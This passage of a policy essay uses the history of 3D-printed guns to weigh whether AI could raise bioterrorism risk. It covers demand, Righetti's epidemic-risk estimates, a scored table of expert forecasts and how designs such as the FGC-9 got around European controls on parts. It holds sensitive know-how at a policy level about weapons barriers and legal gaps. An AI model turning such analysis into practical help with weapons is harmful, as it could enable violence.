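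Much of the gun record fits the view that demand limits dangerous manufacturing. Most Americans who want a gun can buy one, and homemade guns have mattered most where many people wanted weapons and could not buy enough of them, as in Chechnya and Myanmar. 3D printing met a demand that already existed among hobbyists, criminals and rebels, but far fewer people want biological weapons.

The rarity of attacks is strong evidence that demand is very low only if many people could carry one out, and experts disagree widely about how many could. Two specialists estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes. One put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, the other at 40 to 70. If only a few dozen people could do it, the lack of attacks would be unsurprising whatever the demand. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that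 there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier.

### The reply that a few people are enough

The usual answer to the view that demand is the limit is that some people still want such weapons, even if few do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that many malicious but otherwise average people exist, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it" if killing millions becomes easy. The cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that people who want mass death can also have money and followers. It failed with biological weapons but killed 14 people with a chemical one on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The case supports both sides, since the cult wanted mass death but killed with the weapon that was easier to make.

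In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), GovAI researcher Luca Righetti quantified the disagreement. He estimated how many people worldwide could make a dangerous virus, what share of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would start an epidemic. He put the share who would try at only about 0.3 in a million, even among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He then considered a scenario with no new safeguards, in which a future AI system enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus and also helped with planning.

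In that scenario, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

These estimates are structured guesses. Righetti's range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13%, and no trial has shown an AI system producing the jump in ability that he assumes. He also assumes that easier access would double the share of less qualified people who try, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. There is some evidence that demand can grow when people believe a weapon is easy to make. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group considered biological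 weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

Still, the calculation shows why low demand is less reassuring for some weapons than for others. One more person with a printed gun can kill a few people, but if one more person could start an epidemic, even a very small number of willing attackers would matter. The rarity of attacks therefore doesn't show that AI adds no danger. The calculation doesn't refute the more modest claim that most people who gain an ability will never use it, and a forecast that counts capable people as attackers will be far too high.

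### Five disputed questions

The three views part on five questions.

| Question | Printed guns are a warning | Know-how still limits | Demand still limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did experts get amateurs wrong? | Yes, they underestimated them and may do so again | Perhaps for guns, but for biological weapons the usual error has been alarm | They studied what people could do and neglected what people wanted |
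| Which barriers to making a gun fell? | Skill, and the need for controlled parts | Mainly the shaping of parts, which a printer does | Often ones that were stopping few people, because other guns were available |
| Does practical skill travel online? | Yes, through groups that test designs and answer questions | The part that fits into words does | It may, but mostly to people who already want it |
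| Can AI teach that skill? | Increasingly, and in private | It can advise, but it can't train hands or replace a team | Possibly, but it makes easier weapons easier too |
| Does ability lead to use? | Often enough to matter if one attack could kill thousands | Too few people have had the ability for anyone to know | Rarely |

The history of printed guns can help answer the questions about experts, barriers and online learning. It is little help with the question of AI teaching, because the FGC-9 and the community around it came before capable chatbots. Guns provide plenty of data on whether ability leads to use, but people also want them for sport, self-defence and collecting.

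## What experts predicted and what happened

The argument that printed guns are a warning about AI starts from the claim that experts underestimated amateurs, and enough time has passed to check that claim. Between 2012 and 2021, officials, police officers, scholars, journalists and gun makers made many public predictions about printed guns, and they erred in both directions. Some misjudged how good the weapons would be or how fast they would improve, and others misjudged who would use them or for what. The same person could make one of these errors and avoid another. For example, a police officer in 2013 could be right that better guns were coming but wrong that people would use them to hijack trains.

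### How good the first guns were

Several governments printed guns in 2013 and tried to fire them. British government scientists made one from downloaded plans, and it failed to fire, according to TCT Magazine's *Govt tests 3D printed guns, New Scientist reports*. Police in New South Wales printed a version of the Liberator that suffered a "catastrophic misfire", and their commissioner thought it could have seriously injured the shooter, according to Popular Science (2013). *Printing Insecurity* (Walther, 2014), a review of the security implications, reports that the Austrian interior ministry's experts judged the gun deadly but had to replace part of it after every shot.

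The U.S. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, ran the most thorough tests. It made several copies of the Liberator. One exploded, while others fired with enough force to kill, according to HuffPost.

Alarmed and calm observers could both find support in these results. Dezeen's *German police test 3D-printed gun* reproduces a speech in which Andrew Scipione, the New South Wales police commissioner, warned that such guns were "undetectable, untraceable, cheap and easy to make" and would kill. New Statesman (2013) called them "significantly inferior to the real deal". The Liberator could kill but was a poor gun, and most people who looked at it closly said roughly that. Scipione's "easy to make" is harder to defend, since his own officers' gun had just blown up. The Register's headline understated the danger by wrongly denying that the gun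 worked.

### How fast they would improve

People who expected printed guns to improve were right, though they rarely said when this would happen. On 21 May 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security warned in a bulletin that better technology and cheaper printers would probably make more sophisticated printed guns easier to get, according to Fox News' *Homeland Security bulletin warns 3D printed guns may be impossible to stop*. In *The right to bear 3D-printed arms*, Woudhuysen also expected costs to fall and the guns to become more accurate and durable. In November 2013 Earl Griffith, the head of ATF's firearms technology branch, told reporters he fully expected other models.

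The tone of these warnings implied that printed guns would matter sooner than they did. The FGC-9, the first printed gun to make a serious difference outside the United States, came out almost seven years after the Liberator. Cody Wilson, the Liberator's creator, was the most premature. In May 2013, when all he had was one fragile pistol, he said that some states forbid people to own firearms, "and that's not true anymore", according to the BBC's *Working gun made with 3D printer*.

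N.R. Jenzen-Jones, an arms specialist, made the most careful early forecast in a chapter of the Small Arms Survey's *Behind the Curve* (2015), after consulting gun designers, armourers and people in the printing industry. He wrote that printing a gun took considerable skill and a good deal of work by hand, and was not a case of "click, print, fire". Plastic printed guns, he said, were cheap but weak, while metal ones worked well but required machines that cost far too much for private buyers. He expected those machines to remain too expensive for many years unless the technology advanced significantly.

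Jenzen-Jones was right about metal printers, which still cost about $100,000 in 2021, but hybrid firearms did not need them. He had pointed out that improvised guns made by traditional methods outperformed anything a hobbyist could print, and the hybrid designers in effect combined the two approaches. His forecast shows that someone can judge each technology correctly and still fail to predict that people will use them together.

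The Homeland Security bulletin made a related mistake. It suggested that future designs might contain even less metal than the Liberator, or none, and so be harder to detect, but the designs that later spread most widely still had metal parts.

By 2018 several well-informed people sounded unworried about printed guns. Wilson now said that using a printer to make a gun was a "difficult thing" and that he had not heard of a criminal using his plans (Reints, 2018, *3D-Printed Gun Maker to Sell Blueprints Online, Despite Lawsuits*). He was fighting in court for the right to distribute those plans, so he had reason to understate the danger, just as he had reason to overstate the gun's importance in 2013.

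In an October 2018 Fortune article, *3D-Printed Guns Aren't as Threatening as You Think*, the technology investor Reichental (2018) stressed the skill needed to make a printed gun and expected the difficulty to put many people off. But he also thought it realistic that anyone with a printer might soon make a low-budget gun. The FGC-9 appeared 17 months later, with instructions for people who had little experience of making weapons.

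Experts may have been calm in 2018 partly because designers had been publishing fewer new plans. Anyone who judged the technology by its recent record would have seen a fad in decline.

### The agency that was not looking

The clearest case of official complacency came later and is unusually well documented. The *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Monitoring* (2021), by the Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice, ATF's parent department, examined how ATF had followed printed guns since 2013. The auditors began fieldwork in May 2020, about two months after the release of the FGC-9.

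ATF officials told the auditors that the risk was low. The officials thought that making a gun with a printer required "a sophisticated level of technical knowledge that the average individual lacks", and that printing would not be realistic until good printers became much cheaper. The auditors calculated that buying a printer and making a handgun with a printed frame already cost slightly less than buying a complete gun kit.

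The auditors found that the ATF officials they asked were largely unaware of the latest designs. The FBI had tested one in 2019, found it lethal and warned other agencies, yet these officials had not heard of it. Only one person at ATF was considered the expert on the subject. In a full report in 2018, ATF's San Francisco intelligence centre had noted that printers were getting better and faster and that new designs kept appearing, but ATF never officially distributed the report.

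ATF's main evidence for low risk was that it had seen only 12 cases between August 2016 and June 2020. This count is poor evidence that cases were rare, because ATF's national gun-tracing system had no proper way for police to record that a gun was printed. ATF had to ask its field offices one by one to get the figure.

The officials had a stronger case when they said that American criminals seldom used printers because they had easier ways to get a gun, legal and illegal. The auditors accepted that the vast majority of ghost guns at the time came from kits, not printers, but predicted that people barred from owning guns might turn to printing if new rules made kits harder to buy. This prediction is more useful than most because it gives a cause and a condition, so someone can check it. New York later recorded fewer ghost guns overall but more printed ones, which is consistent with the prediction,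 though one city isn't enough to confirm it.

### Who would use them

Forecasters disagreed more about who would use homemade guns than about the guns themselves. Victoria Baines of Europol, the European Union's police agency, told the BBC in May 2013 that criminals would for now keep getting firearms in traditional ways, but that some risks might emerge as the technology became cheaper and easier to use. Both predictions were about right, but people seldom quote them, perhaps because they were unremarkable.

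Police elsewhere in Europe were more worried. That October, The New York Times reported that they knew of no violence with printed guns but feared it was "just a matter of time". About a week later, Greater Manchester Police announced that they had found parts of a printed gun in a raid on a gang. An officer called it "a really significant discovery", according to Dezeen's *3D-printed gun trigger found by Greater Manchester police*. People who owned 3D printers recognised the objects from the photographs. Steadman (2013) explained the same day, in *3D-printed gun seized in Manchester is actually spare printer parts*, that they were spare parts for a printer. The BBC's lunchtime radio news still carried the police version after people had pointed out the mistake to its journalists, according to LSE's *Lessons from the fabricated 3D Printer Gun Story* (2013).

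The Manchester officers misidentified what they had found, but their view of gangs was closer to the truth than it seemed at the time. In November 2023 the head of Britain's National Crime Agency called printing guns "disturbingly easy" and said criminals were increasingly downloading designs because the police had restricted the supply of ordinary illegal guns, according to RUSI's *Printing 3D guns is 'disturbingly easy'* (2023).

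Jenzen-Jones expected black-market guns to remain "far more appealing" to individuals and armed groups for the foreseeable future, since they were better than homemade guns and often no more expensive. That held in most places. The British exception follows from his reasoning, because homemade guns become more appealing when good illegal ones grow scarce.

Walther suggested in 2014 that printed guns would mostly appear in rich countries, among people who could already get ordinary guns and wanted a novelty. He called this a hypothesis that was too early to test. He was roughly right about the geography, since most of the places where UNIDIR's 2026 list shows production growing are rich regions. But he underestimated the threat by focusing on novelty seekers. UNIDIR attributes most of the production to organised crime groups and traffickers, and Walther's hypothesis does not account for the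 rebels in Myanmar.

Two people in Wisconsin predicted the smallest effect. In the summer of 2018, Wilson had settled a lawsuit with the US government and was about to put his plans back online. Dan Marcon, who ran a shooting business, told WPR's *3D Printable Gun Plans Available For Download Aug. 1* that he didn't expect many people to make the gun, because firing a live cartridge from printed plastic was too dangerous. Anneliese Dickman, who campaigned for gun control, also expected little effect on the number of guns, although she objected to letting people avoid background checks. A federal judge then stopped Wilson from posting the files for free, so the release they were discussing didn't happen as planned.

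Almost everyone expected people to print whole guns, and few seem to have anticipated that small printed accessories might find a bigger market. The Inspector General's auditors mention a West Virginia man who printed hundreds of devices that make a rifle fire automatically and supplied them to hundreds of people, including some he had reason to believe were members of an extremist movement.

### Hijackings and assassinations

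The most prominent predictions of 2013, about what people would do with printed guns, were also the least accurate. After *Mail on Sunday* reporters carried the Liberator onto a Eurostar train, Lord West said that such weapons were "very difficult to detect" and that people would have to reconsider security checks, according to The Washington Times (2013). The train operator began an urgent investigation. Some politicians and journalists raised the possibility of hijacked planes and another 11 September. A law enforcement source told Fox News that the guns threatened events attended by the president, and asked whether America was ready for "pat-downs at every event".

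The stunt proved less than it seemed to, because the reporters had brought no ammunition and their pistol lacked a part it needed to fire. The same was true of Israeli journalists who twice took a printed gun into their parliament. Walther argued in 2014 that even a working Liberator would be of little use to a hijacker, because he could not control the other passengers after firing his only shot, whereas he could use a knife repeatedly.

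Over the next decade, nobody is known to have hijacked a train or plane with a printed gun, or to have used one in a high-profile assassination. American airport screeners found printed guns at checkpoints in six incidents between January 2017 and July 2020, but that count does not include any they missed.

The warnings seem unlikely to have prevented many attacks, because governments did little that was new. Congress renewed its existing ban on undetectable firearms in December 2013 without strengthening it, and Britain clarified that a 1968 law already covered printed guns. A simpler explanation for what happened is that hijackings and assassinations are rare, and that people who plan them have better weapons available.

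ATF and its partner agencies misjudged how printed guns would be used. HuffPost reported in November 2013 that they worried about assassins and about guns being carried into secure buildings, and were less concerned that printed guns would become common on the street. Printed guns later turned up mainly in ordinary crime and among extremists, where they did not need to get past a metal detector.

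Lord West and American officials had predicted that printed guns would be used in assassinations, and the killing of Brian Thompson in December 2024 belatedly proved them partly right. They thought printed guns suited assassination because metal detectors might miss them, but Thompson was killed outdoors, where this made no difference.

### Scoring the predictions

According to Walther, Jensen-Haxel argued in a 2012 law review article, before the Liberator existed, that efforts to limit the supply of guns would fail once people could print the components they needed. Rabinovitch's *Wiki Weapons & War* (2016) predicted "significant challenges to domestic security systems worldwide in the near future". RAND's *Four Ways 3D Printing May Threaten Security* (2018) described new tools for criminals over the next few decades, and the research paper behind it looked ahead to 2040.

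| Who and when | Prediction | Time horizon | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Haxel, 2012 | Printing will undermine controls on gun supply | None | By 2020 one design needed nothing that European law regulated, but printed guns were still marginal in 2026 | Partly right |
| The Register, May 2013 | Nobody can print a working gun | None | Some Liberators worked, and much better guns followed | Too calm about quality |
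| Wilson, May 2013 | Bans on owning guns no longer work | Already true | The first widely practical design came in 2020 | Too early |
| Baines, Europol, May 2013 | Criminals will keep to their usual sources, but risks may grow | "As time goes on" | Both happened | Right |
| Lord West, May 2013 | Guns that are hard to detect will be "a real problem" | None | No known hijacking, and no high-profile assassination for a decade | Too alarmed about purpose |
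| Homeland Security, May 2013 | Better printed guns will become easier to get | None | They did, over about seven years | Right about direction |
| European police, October 2013 | Violence is only a matter of time | None | It came | Right, but almost impossible to get wrong |
| Griffith, ATF, November 2013 | Other models will follow | None | They did | Right |
| US agencies, November 2013 | The danger is in secure places more than on the street | None | Mostly the reverse | Wrong about purpose, in both directions |
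| Walther, December 2014 | Printing creates no new security concerns | "At the moment" | True of the Liberator, but not of later guns | Right at the time |
| Jenzen-Jones, 2015 | Criminals and armed groups will prefer black-market guns | "Foreseeable future" | Mostly true, less so where supply was tight | Mostly right about users |
| Jenzen-Jones, 2015 | Good printed guns will stay out of private reach, because metal printers cost too much | "Many years" | Metal printers stayed expensive, but hybrids did not need them | Too calm about speed |
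| Rabinovitch, 2016 | Significant challenges to security worldwide | "Near future" | Seizures on several continents | Too vague to score |
| Marcon and Dickman, 2018 | Few extra guns in Wisconsin | None | A judge blocked the free release | Not a fair test |
| RAND, 2018 | New tools for criminals and new security threats | "Next few decades" | Too soon to say | Not yet due |
| Wilson, August 2018 | Criminals want "a real gun that works" | None | Most still do, but organised crime also took up printing | Too calm about users |
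| Reichental, October 2018 | Lack of skill will put many people off | None | A much easier design came out 17 months later | Too calm about speed |
| Reichental, October 2018 | Nobody can equip an army with printed guns | "Foreseeable future" | Myanmar's rebels used them mainly for training and to capture better weapons | Right so far |
| ATF officials, 2020–21 | The risk is low because most people lack the skill | "Currently" | Production has risen significantly since 2020 | Too calm about speed |

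Experts therefore did underestimate printed guns in one respect. Those who were too calm were usually wrong about how fast the technology would progress, and most of them spoke between 2015 and 2021, when they had more evidence than the commentators of 2013. The alarmed commentators of 2013 were mostly wrong about what the guns would be used for. The two errors call for different corrections when the gun case is applied to AI. Allowing for faster progress would have helped ATF in 2020 but made Lord West's forecast worse.

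Some of the calm statements also described the present more than they predicted the future. Jenzen-Jones wrote about obstacles that people "currently" faced, and ATF officials said what printing required at the time. Even an accurate description can mislead a reader who takes it as a forecast for the next five years, and an agency planning for those years needs a forecast as well.

### Why these predictions are a biased sample

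An error rate calculated from the table would be misleading, because people remember predictions that turned out to be spectacularly wrong or that support a story they want to tell. The Register's headline survives because it looks foolish now, and Lord West's warning survives because it was dramatic. Many cautious remarks like Baines's have probably been forgotten. Most of the surviving statements are also in English, and about half respond to the release of the Liberator, so the people who made them were reading the same news and often one another.

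Hindsight also distorts the record. In a letter to a senator in November 2013, six months after the Liberator appeared, ATF (2013) wrote that its specialists had seen printing materials get stronger and had concluded it was "a matter of time" before somebody tried to make a complete gun. They may well have concluded this before the Liberator appeared, but a prediction first reported after the event deserves little credit.

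Many of the other predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. The Independent's *How to stop a plastic gun murder* warned that without controls there would "one day" be such a murder, but set no deadline. Even RAND's paper, the only forecast here that names a year, consists partly of scenarios of what could happen. RAND concedes that the bleakest of these, in which terrorists print swarms of drones, "might not be likely in 2040".

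Rautio and Broms (2024), two Finnish researchers, were more systematic. In *Security scenarios*, they combined five forecasting techniques, including an expert panel, to work out how printed guns might develop and what that would mean for the police, customs and the armed forces. They concluded that easy manufacturing could rapidly increase the number of guns, and that networks of makers could supply people who previously had no access to them. They did not check the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a complete set of predictions, including the unremarkable ones.

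## Which barriers to making a gun fell and which held

The experts who were too calm about printed guns were mostly right about the barriers at the time. Several of those barriers later fell, for different reasons, while others barely changed. The table compares what an amateur who wanted to print a gun faced in 2013 with what a similar person faces in 2026.

| Barrier | In 2013 | In 2026 | What moved it | Evidence |
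|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of equipment | A printer usually cost over $1,000 | A basic one costs $200–250 | The consumer market | Good |
| Design skill | Few designs, and poor ones | Free designs that work well | Hobbyist designers | Good |
| Regulated parts | A durable printed gun needed them | Hybrids do not | Designers, in response to the law | Good |
| Quality of instructions | Mostly for people with workshop skills | Detailed guides for beginners | Online groups | Fair |
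| Skill in making | High | Lower, but still needed | Better printers, simpler designs | Weak |
| Danger to the maker | High | Lower with the best designs | Design | Weak |
| Time | Slow, with unreliable results | Probably shorter, still substantial | Better printers | Weak |
| Legal risk | High in most rich countries, low in the US | The same or higher | New laws | Good on penalties, weak on deterrence |
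| Ammunition | Makers needed factory ammunition | Most still do | Little so far | Fair |

### Price of equipment

Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2015 that consumer printers typically cost thousands of dollars, though several models had dropped below $1,000. Veilleux-Lepage's *CTRL, HATE, PRINT* (2021), an article on terrorists' interest in printed weapons, lists many good printers under $1,000 and basic ones for $200. Pathak's *Print & Fire* (2025) gives a range of $200 to $1,500. So the cheapest printers seem to have stopped getting much cheaper by about 2021, and since then buyers have mostly got better machines for similar money. This is the best-documented change of the nine, because shops publish their prices and the estimates roughly agree.

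A cheap printer matters more where other guns are expensive. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, estimates in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* that a black-market gun in Europe costs about £5,000, and a printed one a few hundred pounds at most. The second figure seems to leave out the maker's time and failed attempts, but printing would still be cheaper after some correction for these. Jenzen-Jones noted that buyers in some illegal markets could get an automatic rifle for a few hundred dollars, so printing would have no price advantage there.

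### Design skill and instructions

In 2013 anyone who wanted a better printed gun than the Liberator more or less had to invent it. Copying a factory gun did not work, because plastic parts are weaker than the metal ones they replace and usually need a new design. Jenzen-Jones describes a test in which a printed rifle frame broke after six shots. Defense Distributed changed the design, and a later version lasted for more than 600. By 2026, according to Veillon, the best designs could fire thousands of rounds, though he cites no tests.

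Designing a good gun is probably still hard, but very few people have to do it. Design skill differs from the other barriers because everybody can use one person's successful design. A person who downloads the improved frame does not need to know why the first one broke.

Instructions improved alongside the designs. UNIDIR concluded in its 2024 report on craft production that easy access to know-how and ready-made guidance removes barriers for newcomers such as "enthusiasts and youth". It based this on a survey of governments, interviews and published research. Nobody seems to have compared how well beginners do with older and newer guides, or separated the effect of the guides from the effect of help from online groups.

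### Two ways around controls on parts

Much of Europe controls the important parts of a gun. This made sense when those parts were hard to make and had no other use, because a government that controlled them controlled nearly all good guns. Until hybrids arrived, people who printed guns in Europe had to choose between a gun like the Liberator and a durable one that needed controlled parts.

Dass writes that Jacob Duygu created the FGC-9 mainly to get around European gun laws. A designer with that aim could use the legal list of controlled parts as a specification of what the new gun had to do without. The law relied on the engineering assumption that a good gun needs certain parts. That stopped being true in 2020, although the law had not changed and nobody had found a mistake in its wording.

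Hybrids made factory parts less necessary partly by relying more on the maker's skill, because the maker had to do work the factory would otherwise have done. The Urutau's designers then tried to reduce the skill required, which is why its reported ease of construction drew so much attention. European governments also kept a control that doesn't depend on parts, since making a gun without permission remained a crime whatever the method.

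American designers had a much easier problem because federal law restricted only the frame, so that was the only part they had to make. Jenzen-Jones warned in 2015 that people could print the regulated parts wherever the law covered only certain components. People who bought nearly finished frames did not need a printer. US authorities seized 1,758 privately made firearms in 2016 and 19,344 in 2021, according to *The growing and multifaceted global threat* (2024), a working paper by the Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR. Many of them appear to have been assembled from factory-made parts. The biggest recorded surge in homemade guns therefore owed more to the law's narrow definition of a firearm than to 3D printing.

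The two cases call for different policies. A government can close the American gap by regulating more parts or by changing what counts as a gun. New York City has restricted shipments of ghost guns. Kriegstein reports that police there seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. Regulating more parts does much less to stop hybrids, which are designed to need none of those parts. The goods used to make them have too many ordinary buyers for a government to license them all.

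One country's narrow definition can also weaken stricter laws elsewhere. In 2022 an INTERPOL operation broke up a group in Ecuador that had bought gun parts in Florida shops and smuggled them home. In an account included in UNIDIR's report, INTERPOL estimates that the group used printers and other computer-controlled machines to produce about five rifles a week.

### Skill, danger and time

Jenzen-Jones judged that printing a gun in 2013 took more technical expertise than making many of the workshop guns that outperformed printed ones. Many people had assumed the opposite. Since then, printers have automated adjustments that their owners used to make, and designers have tried to simplify the remaining work. Pathak says that makers need less and less knowledge, which is plausible, but offers no measurement.

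Specialists still describe the work as difficult. Dass writes that printed guns take considerable skill, time and effort, and that the quality of the weapon depends heavily on the maker's experience. The Jamestown Foundation's *Interest in 3D-Printed Firearms Rising Among Islamist Militants* says that making a gun that rivals a factory model takes "skill, time, effort, and experimentation".

Individual cases support the same conclusion, but only weakly. When police searched the home of Dean Morrice, a British neo-Nazi and former army driver, in 2020, they found two printers, a set of instructions and a printed weapon that did not work. He might have lacked the skill, or the police might have arrived before he finished. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) reports that a raid in Kaiapoi in October 2026 found five working printed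 guns among hundreds of printed parts. This case is just as ambiguous, because the district commander thought the guns that did not yet work might have worked later.

To measure how far the skill barrier has fallen, researchers would need to know how many people try to print a gun and fail. Most failed guns are presumably thrown away, and the people who made them have good reason not to tell anyone.

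The danger to the maker has fallen for anyone who uses a good design and makes it well. Enthusiasts who built the Liberator got between one and 11 shots before it broke, and some of the copies that police and federal agents tested blew up. Veilleux-Lepage later rated hybrids as comparable to conventional guns in durability, which implies a large improvement. But that rating applies to properly made guns, and a beginner can't easily tell whether their own is one. There seems to be no count of injuries to makers, so it is unclear how many people the remaining danger deters.

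There is less evidence about time than about the other barriers. The Brussels Times' *3D printed weapons* describes printing a gun in 2013 as "a tedious, slow and costly process" that often gave unstable results. Better printers should have reduced failed attempts, though Dass still lists time among the main burdens. Time probably matters less to people who sell guns than to someone who wants one gun. The Kaiapoi workshop had five printers, and one was running when the police came in.

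### Legal risk and ammunition

Legal risk remains a barrier, and in several countries it has grown. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom already banned unlicensed gunmaking by any method when the Liberator appeared. Japanese police arrested a man for possessing printed guns in 2014. New South Wales made it a crime in 2015 to possess the files for printing a gun, and Singapore passed a similar law in 2021. But US federal law has generally let people make guns for their own use.

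Recent cases show that the penalties are enforced. On 6 November 2026 a British court jailed Luke Fortune, a 23-year-old from near Bristol, for 13 years and eight months, according to the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed for 13 years*. Fortune had made one printed sub-machine gun, but the sentence also covered a business converting blank-firing guns, so it doesn't show what a court would give for the printed gun alone. The man arrested in Kaiapoi faces several charges, including possessing a digital blueprint with intent to make a weapon illegally.

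It is harder to say how many people the law deters or stops. Dass's database of incidents up to March 2024 includes 20 far-right cases. Somebody fired the gun in one of them, and the police stepped in first in the other 19. The true rate of police success must be lower than this 95% by an unknown amount, because the database consists of reported arrests, raids and discoveries, and so leaves out anyone who made a gun and never attracted attention. Still, the cases show that police in many countries can catch such people before an attack.

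Ammunition has also remained a barrier, at least where the law restricts its sale. The 2024 working paper by the Small Arms Survey and its partners found that private gunmakers tend to design their guns for the factory ammunition available locally. It mentions exceptions and says that research on homemade ammunition is very limited. Fortune, who had the tools to convert guns at home, had bought more than 1,000 bullets.

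The 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, may show what can happen when an attacker does without factory ammunition. The attacker killed two people using homemade ammunition and homemade guns, some with printed components. The Conversation's *Gun control is dead, and we killed it* reports that the guns jammed frequently and that he cursed them on his livestream. Veilleux-Lepage points out that either the guns or the ammunition may have been at fault, so the case is suggestive at best.

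Veillon argues that the ammunition barrier is no longer firm and is weakening as hobbyists document their experiments. But he concedes that production "remains inconsistent and dangerous" and far from an industrial scale. His evidence shows that people are working on the problem, which is also how the barrier of regulated parts began to fall, but not that any armed group can supply itself.

### What a forecaster could have watched

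Printers became cheaper, and mostly for the same reason easier to use, because millions of people and businesses wanted them for purposes other than making guns. The need for regulated parts fell because a small number of people set out to remove it, and deliberate work of this kind also made designs and instructions easier to get. The skill needed to make a gun fell for both reasons, which adds to the confusion about it.

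Anyone can follow the first kind of change in ordinary market data. *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth*, from the market research firm CONTEXT, reports that shipments of entry-level printers rose 26% in 2025, with Chinese companies supplying over 90% of them. In the first quarter of 2026, shipments were up 39% on a year earlier, according to All3DP's *The Squeezed Middle*. 3DPrint.com's *AM Asia Watch* reports that China exported 2.46 million 3D printers of all kinds between January and April, 44.7% more than in the same months of 2025.

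"Entry-level" in these figures covers any printer priced up to $2,500, about ten times the price of a basic machine. According to Fabbaloo's *Entry-Level 3D Printer Sales Surge as Industry Revenue Climbs 32%*, CONTEXT attributes much of the growth to print farms, businesses that run many cheap printers side by side, and not to individuals. Shipments can therefore jump without a similar jump in the number of people who own a printer, let alone the number who want to print a gun.

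A forecaster who watched only market prices would also have known that one obstacle was disappearing, but not when somebody would take advantage of it. Some printers already cost as little as $200 in the mid-2010s, but the FGC-9 did not appear until 2020. For several years the equipment was cheap enough, but the design did not yet exist.

Deliberate efforts are harder to track. Designers often announce their aims, as Cody Wilson did in 2012 and the Urutau's designers did in their manifesto, but plenty of people announce things they never achieve. Counting new designs would not have helped either, since the number fell shortly before the FGC-9 appeared. The best clue was probably the obstacle designers were complaining about, since they were likely to work on it next.

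### The objection that workshops could always make guns

Some specialists doubt that 3D printing changed much. Veilleux-Lepage wrote in 2021 that printers "do not necessarily represent a true paradigmatic shift" in what armed groups can do, since such groups had made their own guns long before. Jenzen-Jones said much the same in 2015.

Several sources support this. By Veilleux-Lepage's account, the great majority of guns used in British crime in 2011–12, before the Liberator existed, were improvised or modified. Dutch police seize about 5,000 firearms a year, and around 40% of them are converted or modified, according to the 2024 working paper. In UNIDIR's survey, 58 of the 80 governments that replied reported homemade guns in use or production in their countries. Between 19 and 32 governments reported each of the five methods the survey asked about, including printing. None of the 31 African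 governments had come across printing, though skilled gunsmiths in Ghana make working automatic weapons.

So people made guns outside factories before printing, and printing may have added little in places with established gunsmiths or a good supply of convertible guns. The objection is weaker as a claim about who can make a gun. The Polish resistance needed engineers and a network of workshops, and a Ghanaian gunsmith needs time to learn the trade. A hobbyist with a printer still needs some skill, but can start without a gunsmith's training or a network of engineers and workshops.

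If that is the main change, printed guns should be most common where laws are strict and gunsmiths are scarce, and the survey partly supports this. Western countries increasingly report printed guns, while Africa mostly reports guns that craftsmen make from scratch. Latin America reports plenty of both, which fits less well. In Quebec, printed guns made up about 1% of the seized firearms that the provincial forensic laboratory examined each year between 2016 and 2022, and as much as 14% in 2023. The rise comes from one year at one laboratory, and the guns that police send there may not be typical of those they seize. Still, a long tradition of workshop gunmaking can't explain such a sudden rise.

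Despite the objection, Veilleux-Lepage warned in the same article that the technology was developing at "phenomenal speed" and that the lack of prominent attacks should not reassure anyone.

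## How online communities pass on practical skill

Most of the people who improved printed guns after 2018 lived in different countries and knew each other only by pseudonyms, but together they produced designs and instructions that some beginners could follow. The best-documented group is Deterrence Dispensed, the network behind the FGC-9. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Rajan Basra, who studies radicalisation at King's College London.

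### JStark and Deterrence Dispensed

In *Behind the Mask*, Basra (2023) used podcasts, chatrooms and social media accounts to reconstruct the life of Jacob Duygu, the designer known as JStark1809. Duygu was a German born to Kurdish parents and had trained with a rifle in the German army. He could have applied for a gun licence, but he objected to needing anyone's permission. He thought about smuggling gun parts into Germany but dropped the idea because he feared a long prison sentence.

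In September 2018 Duygu looked at some of Cody Wilson's rifle plans with what he called "untrained eyes" and told Wilson on Twitter that they were useless. Wilson told him to fix them himself. They discussed designs and might have worked together, but police arrested Wilson that month on an unrelated charge, and Wilson's file-sharing site had long outages. Meanwhile, Duygu had been commenting on other people's designs and messaging likely recruits. A few answered, and they became Deterrence Dispensed.

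The group's online community had almost 1,000 users by August 2019, though many probably never designed or made anything. An early American recruit, known as Ivan the Troll, said that members did not tell one another their names or locations and that no developer depended on any other. Duygu announced the FGC-9 in March 2019 and released it a year later. Membership grew rapidly after he appeared, masked, in a documentary in November 2020.

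German police searched his flat and took him in for questioning in June 2021, after an electronic payment company reported him. He died at 28, shortly after they released him. Deterrence Dispensed carried on and helped to produce the Urutau three years later, so by then the group's knowledge evidently did not depend on its founder.

### Designers, testers and writers

Duygu based the FGC-9 on an earlier gun, and people still argue about how much credit he owes its designer. Ivan the Troll adapted the method that made the FGC-9 accurate from a member of a different online community.

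Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*, found signs of the same division of labour across the whole hobby. They recorded 2,133 entries for printed-gun plans, many of them duplicates or variants. Besides the main designer, some entries credited people who had helped with the design, tested it or given advice. Most of the names listed as main designer appeared on one to four entries, while the two most prolific appeared on 332 and 232.

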